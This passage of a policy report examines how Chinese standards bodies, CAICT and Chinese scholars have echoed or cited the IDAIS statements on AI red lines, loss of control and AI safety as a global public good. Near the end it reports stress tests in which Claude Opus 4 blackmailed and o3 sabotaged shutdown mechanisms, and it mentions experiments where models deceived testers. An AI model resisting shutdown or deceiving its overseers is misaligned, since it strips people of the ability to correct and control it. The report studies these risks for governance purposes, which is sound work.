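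The framework's remedies are also much weaker than those in the Beijing statement. For the risk that AI becomes uncontrollable, the committee's table lists only one technical measure, emergency management and control for AI systems in key sectors such as government and critical infrastructure.

TC260 went further in September 2025 with Framework 2.0. Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) reports that the framework has a new appendix of principles with human control at the top. It suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. This resembles the shutdown measures in the Ditchley and Venice statements, but emergency stops are so common in engineering that the resemblance is weak evidence that TC260 drew on the statements. Sheehan and Singer link the changes to advances in AI over the previous year, including the spread of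 open-source models and the arrival of reasoning models. They do not mention IDAIS, but they were analysing policy rather than comparing texts and could have missed a borrowed phrase.

The frameworks are not binding, but they can lead to rules. Four months after publishing the first one, TC260 released a draft plan for the technical standards needed to carry it out. If IDAIS wording appeared in a later framework or standard, it would therefore matter more inside China than the same wording in the Paris initiative.

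TC260's ethics and safety guidelines of May 2026 are less closely related to the dialogues. They emphasise "human leadership over AI systems", according to the World Internet Conference (2026), but *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (SESEC, 2026) notes that they create no new rules. They cover everyday matters such as personal information, automated decisions and the labelling of AI-generated content.

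An expert report for the World Internet Conference in November 2025 comes closer to the Venice proposals. The Cyberspace Administration organises the conference, and Zeng Yi, another Venice signatory, co-led the report. He and his colleagues propose cross-border early warnings and international emergency procedures that could halt the deployment of a dangerous model. AI Safety in China notes that the official readouts of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mention AI and do not address its safety. Again, the similar proposals can be traced to a signatory, and there is little sign that political leaders shared the concern.

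This report did not compare the wording of the statements with that of two higher-level texts, the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 and Xi's speech at WAIC in July 2026. Either could contain a phrase borrowed from the statements. Xi spoke about preventing loss of control, but that does not show that he drew on IDAIS, because Chinese official documents had discussed the subject for years.

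### Older sources of the same ideas

In 2021, two years before the Ditchley meeting, China's Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms for AI that included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Wu's appeal at the China Development Forum is almost a paraphrase of it. Xue, who later signed IDAIS statements, chaired the advisory body that produced the norms, as Singer and colleagues note. The idea could therefore have come into the dialogues from Chinese policy as easily as the other way around.

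Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, according to China Social Science Network's *为全球人工智能治理提供中国方案* (2024). The Ditchley meeting opened the same day and its statement came out 13 days later, so the initiative cannot have drawn on it. The initiative already included calls to make AI safer and more controllable and to prevent terrorists from misusing it. If a later Chinese document contains only these points, they are far more likely to come from Xi's initiative than from IDAIS, especially if the document cites the initiative, as TC260's does.

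Chinese officials could also have drawn on the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which China and the other signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or unintentionally. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023) reported that Wu's delegation also wanted developing countries to have more say in AI governance.

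The idea of capability thresholds could also have come from another source. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to set levels of risk that would trigger safety measures. The Venice signatories presented their early-warning thresholds as building on voluntary commitments of this kind. Chinese companies later signed a domestic set of safety commitments, which Singer and colleagues describe as China's version of the Seoul promises.

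These earlier texts do not rule out private influence. Xue advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and Xi has written Yao a public letter of praise. In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, and the official readout called for systems of "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". Singer and colleagues think that the experts behind CnAISDA may be influencing the leadership. This is plausible given their access, but they also advise ministries, write papers and attend many other meetings, so even if they did persuade the Politburo, it would be hard to tell how much IDAIS contributed.

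### A named citation, and a modest priority

CAICT, which sits under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, provides the only named citation of the dialogues found in a document from a state-affiliated body. Its earlier *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), published three months after the Venice meeting, surveyed international action on AI risk but did not include IDAIS. The report did discuss Xi's initiative, the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul commitments and an article in *Science* on extreme AI risks, whose co-authors included Yao and Xue.

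Two people from CAICT signed the Shanghai statement in July 2025. Four months later, CAICT published a report that ranked AI risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity. According to AI Safety in China, the report gave loss of control "medium-low priority" because the harm would be very severe but is unlikely in the near term. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries ranked higher. CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control.

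The ranking shows that loss of control was still not an urgent matter for CAICT, even after two signatures from the institution. This does not flatly contradict the Shanghai statement's warning about existing systems, since someone can believe that today's models show early warning signs and still expect a disaster to be some way off.

In January 2026, CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) cited the Venice and Shanghai statements by name, giving each one sentence in a chapter on international cooperation. The Venice sentence mentions catastrophic risks, and the Shanghai sentence says that the scientists want red lines for AI behaviour. The report classes both statements as "track-two dialogue" (二轨对话), meaning talks between people who do not represent their governments, and places them after the work of international organisations and states. It neither endorses nor disputes the proposals. Elsewhere,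 it describes experiments in which models resisted shutdown or deceived their testers, but it does not connect them with IDAIS. In its discussion of China's own safety tests, "red lines" again refers to legal compliance.

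## How have Chinese scholars used the statements, and where do they disagree?

Chinese signatories repeat many of the statements' ideas in their speeches and research, but they often ask for less than the statements do. Accounts of their remarks rarely mention the dialogues, though one signatory co-led a report that names IDAIS. Scholars who put development first mostly accept that advanced AI could escape human control. They disagree about how much weight that danger deserves compared with economic growth and poorer countries' access to AI.

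### What the signatories say on their own

Signatories depart most clearly from the statements on how much to spend on safety. In a roundtable published on 26 March 2024, two weeks after the Beijing meeting, Zhang Hongjiang proposed spending at least 10 or 15 per cent of AI research and development funds on safety, although he had just signed a demand for a third. According to Concordia AI, he justified the spending by the possibility that AI could lead to human extinction, and said that makers of nuclear power equipment spend 95 per cent of their research budgets on safety. Zhang Ya-Qin, who had signed the same demand at Ditchley and in Beijing, asked for 10 per cent at a WAIC forum in July 2024 (Concordia AI, 2024).

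Neither man is reported to have explained the lower figure. Perhaps they accepted a third as part of a joint text but gave Chinese audiences a number that companies might consider. Even 10 per cent was a bold request, and Concordia AI described the position as potentially controversial.

Ji Weidong, a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, supported the full third at the same forum. He may have taken the figure from IDAIS, but the *Science* article on extreme AI risks that Yao and Xue Lan co-wrote also recommends that share.

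Zhang Hongjiang wanted all future AI models to pass a safety or security certification, while the Beijing statement asks for registration only above certain thresholds.

Xue wants countries to agree on safety "bottom lines" and leave ordinary harms to national rules. This fits the Beijing red lines, which cover only extreme dangers. In his China Newsweek interview of March 2024, he argued that countries have "obvious common interests" in preventing loss of control, and compared possible international rules to those for civil aviation. He also called for a ban on military uses of AI, which goes well beyond the statement's red lines on weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks.

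Four months later, Xue made milder suggestions at the WAIC forum. Concordia AI's short summary lists more safety research, self-regulation by industry, closer cooperation between technical experts, and "agile governance", or rules that regulators can adjust quickly. It does not mention the compulsory registration or international audits that he had endorsed in Beijing. The summary may be incomplete, but self-regulation is very different from requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe.

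Zeng Yi stays closer to the statements. At the WAIC forum he explained why AI needs red lines and warned about systems that evolve by themselves. According to the World Internet Conference's *Zeng Yi* (2024), he told a seminar in Beijing on 3 September 2024, days before the Venice meeting ended, that countries try to prevent AI risks because each faces risks it cannot fully anticipate, not to compete for international influence. The Venice signatories, who included Zeng, made much the same argument when they asked states to separate safety cooperation from their competition over capabilities. Zeng spoke before the statement came out, so he may have brought the argument to Venice rather than learned it there.

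Yao gave a more technical reason for concern in his July 2025 interview with Yicai Global. He argued that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design, which makes safety more important as artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks) approaches. The Beijing statement also asks for quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, but Yao won his Turing Award for work on the theory of computation and could easily have reached this view without it.

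The article does not quote Yao on the dialogues. The reporter added a paragraph calling the Shanghai statement the first global appeal to keep AI under human control. This overlooks the 2023 Ditchley statement, which had already warned that AI might escape human control and called for coordinated global action.

#### Open-source models

In February 2025, Fu Ying defended open-source models against Bengio's warnings about them. Two other Chinese signatories, Xue and Zhang Hongjiang, had supported open-source development at the March 2024 roundtable, where Zhang argued that outsiders can verify and review open models more easily.

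None of this contradicts the statements, which do not call for a general ban on open release. The Ditchley statement, which Zhang signed but Fu and Xue did not, calls for registering open-source copies and derivatives above a capability threshold. It is harder to see what a government could do once a dangerous model is on thousands of private computers. The Venice proposal for automatic checks that shut a model down would be difficult to enforce there because users could remove the checks.

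Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), seeks a middle position between open and closed models in the center's *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026), a collection of essays on the misuse of AI by terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors. She accepts that people can strip the safeguards from open models and that developers lose track of how others use them, but argues that closed models concentrate power in a few large companies and can still be misused. She proposes deciding by capability. Developers could openly release general reasoning and programming tools, but would restrict models shown to help with weapons of mass destruction or to be capable of advanced deception.

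This is close to the Venice idea that stricter checks should begin at a set level of capability. But the collection does not name IDAIS, and Xiao presents capability-based release as an emerging international consensus.

### AI safety as a global public good

Xue was working on the idea of AI safety as a global public good before the Venice statement used it as a title. He led the drafting of a report on it in July 2024. That was nine months after the Ditchley statement, which he had not signed, and two months before the Venice statement, which he did sign. His group could have taken the phrase from Ditchley, and the Venice participants could then have drawn on the group's work. Because Xue was involved in both the research and the Venice statement, it makes little sense to treat the statement as the source of the idea in Chinese research.

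Other Chinese experts apply the term to different things. Wei Kai of CAICT, who signed the Shanghai statement a year later, told the 2024 WAIC forum that independent testers provide a public good because they reduce the cost of safety for the whole industry. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *全球人工智能治理与中国方案* ("Global AI governance and China's approach"), want global public goods for development as well as for preventing risk. They propose shared facilities that include computing power, data, open-source communities, and platforms for testing models and exchanging information about risks.

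*全球人工智能治理趋势* ("Trends in global AI governance"), a July 2026 report from Fudan University in Shanghai, puts even more emphasis on development. In it, Yao Xu and colleagues (2026) describe China's contribution to international public goods mainly as open models, cloud infrastructure and training for developing countries. They also note efforts to turn safety tests, risk frameworks and incident reporting into public goods, and consider these a good place to start because they are less politically sensitive than most other topics. That passage, in an earlier chapter on global governance, is much closer to the Venice statement than their account of China's public goods, which is mostly about making AI available to more people.

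### Red lines in the Shanghai framework

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI took the red-line idea furthest in their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, released at WAIC in July 2025. This guideline for companies that build general-purpose models sets red lines and "early warning indicators" for seven areas of risk. Concordia AI's list of those areas overlaps heavily with the Beijing statement.

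| Beijing red line | Closest area in the framework | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Self-replication; uncontrolled autonomous AI research and development | The framework treats copying and improvement separately |
| Power seeking | No separate area | Scheming and collusion may cover part of it |
| Assisting weapon development | Biological and chemical risks | Nuclear weapons are not on the list |
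| Cyberattacks | Cyberoffence | The framework's heading is broader than attacks an AI carries out on its own |
| Deception | Strategic deception and scheming | The framework's heading is not limited to misleading designers or regulators |
| None | Persuasion and manipulation | New area |
| None | Collusion | New area |

The overlap is weak evidence of borrowing, because most people who study extreme AI risks would produce a similar list. Concordia AI itself compares the framework to those that frontier developers use elsewhere.

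The two levels of warning look more distinctive. A model would reach an early warning indicator before a red line, and the Venice signatories proposed similar early-warning thresholds. But Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, had already suggested yellow warning lines and red lines at WAIC in July 2024, two months before Venice, as part of his "45-degree law", under which safety should advance at the same rate as capability. Bengio called for risk thresholds and early-warning mechanisms at the same conference, in a forum that Zhou closed. The two groups were therefore discussing similar ideas at the same conference before either text existed.

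The Shanghai statement is an even less likely source. The dialogue ended only the day before WAIC opened, and the framework came with a long technical report on tests of 18 leading models for signs that they had reached the indicators or red lines. Most of that work must have been done beforehand. Several of the laboratory's scientists and Concordia AI's chief executive did sign the statement, so the framework is another case of participants developing ideas they also promote through IDAIS.

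The framework could still matter more to developers than the statements do. A company cannot easily tell whether its model seeks power "unduly", but it can run a test and compare the result with a threshold. The thresholds may be set at the wrong level, however, and companies are free to ignore them.

### Who names the dialogues?

Zeng, Wang and colleagues mention IDAIS in their November 2025 report for the World Internet Conference. They write that it brings leading experts together to build scientific consensus on extreme risks and advocates international safety standards. Their footnote links to the general page about the dialogues, so they use IDAIS as an example of what academics are doing and don't base an argument on any particular statement. The sentence comes after long passages on the United Nations, national governments, regional bodies and summits, and just before a sentence on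 a statement about AI risk from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit.

This citation comes from participants in the dialogues. Zeng had signed three of the statements, and the report's contributors include Hu Naying of CAICT, who signed the fourth. CAICT's report of January 2026 also comes from an institution with two signatories. These citations show that people close to the dialogues consider them worth mentioning in surveys of AI governance, but they are poor evidence that anyone else does.

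Gu and colleagues come close to citing the Beijing statement, but they do not name it in the text or the references, where they list the *Science* article instead. They write that some leading technical and governance experts have tried to draw red lines for AI systems, for example when a system starts to deceive. This example is looser than the statement's red line on deception. They work at Alibaba and at Xue's institute at Tsinghua, so they very probably knew about the statement.

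These scholars use the red lines to argue that scientists still have to work out which ones are needed, how far each should extend and how to enforce them. The Beijing signatories also wanted more research on measuring red lines, but they asked governments to start registering models immediately.

Yao Xu and colleagues credit a different event, WAIC 2025. They report that experts there warned that risks could grow sharply once models pass certain thresholds, and said developers should deal with safety during research instead of repairing problems afterwards. These points closely resemble the Venice and Shanghai statements, and several signatories spoke at the conference. Later in the report, they recommend unofficial dialogues between academics and think tanks as a way to build agreement when governments are not talking. They do not mention IDAIS there, although it is an obvious example.

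### The case for putting development first

Gu and colleagues use the strongest wording, writing that "not developing is the greatest insecurity and the greatest risk". They object to strict rules that come too early, but they also call loss of control and misuse the central international issue in frontier AI and say that the consequences could be catastrophic. They propose a scientific panel modelled on the UN's climate panel.

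They argue that because little is known about advanced AI and people tend to overestimate what a new technology will do in the short term, regulators may treat a possible risk as one that has already arrived. Heavy rules would then discourage investment, including in research that could make AI safer. They add that delay would be more harmful for China and Europe because both are still catching up with the United States in basic models.

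Alibaba has an obvious interest in this conclusion. Two of the four authors work for the company, and the report includes a box praising its models. But the other two authors come from Xue's institute, so the disagreement is not simply between companies and academics.

Trade is another point of conflict. Gu and colleagues want fair and non-discriminatory market access, while the Beijing signatories wanted access to depend on whether a country's regulation passes an international audit. A government could try to satisfy both by applying the same audit to every country, but countries with small regulatory agencies would find it much harder to pass.

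The Shanghai statement partly answers the claim that regulators are acting too early, since its signatories say that some existing systems already undermine their creators' control. Yao Xu and colleagues cite similar evidence. In one set of tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84 per cent of scenarios when facing shutdown, and in another, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 per cent of runs. Testers designed these situations to provoke bad behaviour, so the figures do not show how often it happens in normal use, but they weaken the claim that deception is purely a future problem.

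Zhang Linghan, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law and a member of the UN's advisory body on AI, objects to building regulation around risk. At the 2024 WAIC forum, she described China's approach as based on values and distinguished immediate risks from uncertain future ones. She called China a "leading follower" and said its rules have to help the technology grow while making clear who is legally responsible for harm.

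In March 2024, Zhang Linghan and other scholars published a draft AI law. According to Concordia AI, it left out a rival draft's list of risky uses that would need advance approval, created no new agency, and exempted free open-source models. The Ditchley statement had called for the opposite on open-source models. But the draft also required annual safety tests for critical systems, including foundation models above an unspecified scale, and required developers of general AI to align it with human values. Zhang later contributed to the World Internet Conference report that names IDAIS.

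On fair access, Yao Xu and colleagues argue that if rich countries set the rules, a few would make decisions that many would have to live with. They report that 93 per cent of people in high-income countries were online in 2023, compared with 27 per cent in low-income ones. Models also work better in English than in most other languages, and users of less common languages may pay several times as much for the same text because models split it into more units. In the Tsinghua CISS collection, Qi Haotian of Peking University similarly warns that broad restrictions could hold back legitimate innovation and raise barriers for countries that develop later.

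This objection has some force against the dialogues, whose participants come mainly from China, North America and Europe. It is weaker against the Venice thresholds, because very few developers in poor countries train models powerful enough to face the strictest checks. Developers there could still lose out if the rules made powerful open models unavailable to them. Zeng and colleagues try to address the concern by making safety the main goal of global governance and inclusion a condition for it, with help for countries that lack the means to take part.

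The position of scholars who favour development fits the Chinese leadership's immediate priority, which Singer and colleagues describe as AI innovation for economic growth, ahead of safety. Even so, Yao Xu and colleagues want firm international red lines for a few intolerable dangers, including systemic loss of control, errors by autonomous weapons and AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure. On other matters, they would let each country choose its own rules, because they do not think states with such different industries and values will agree on a single high standard soon.
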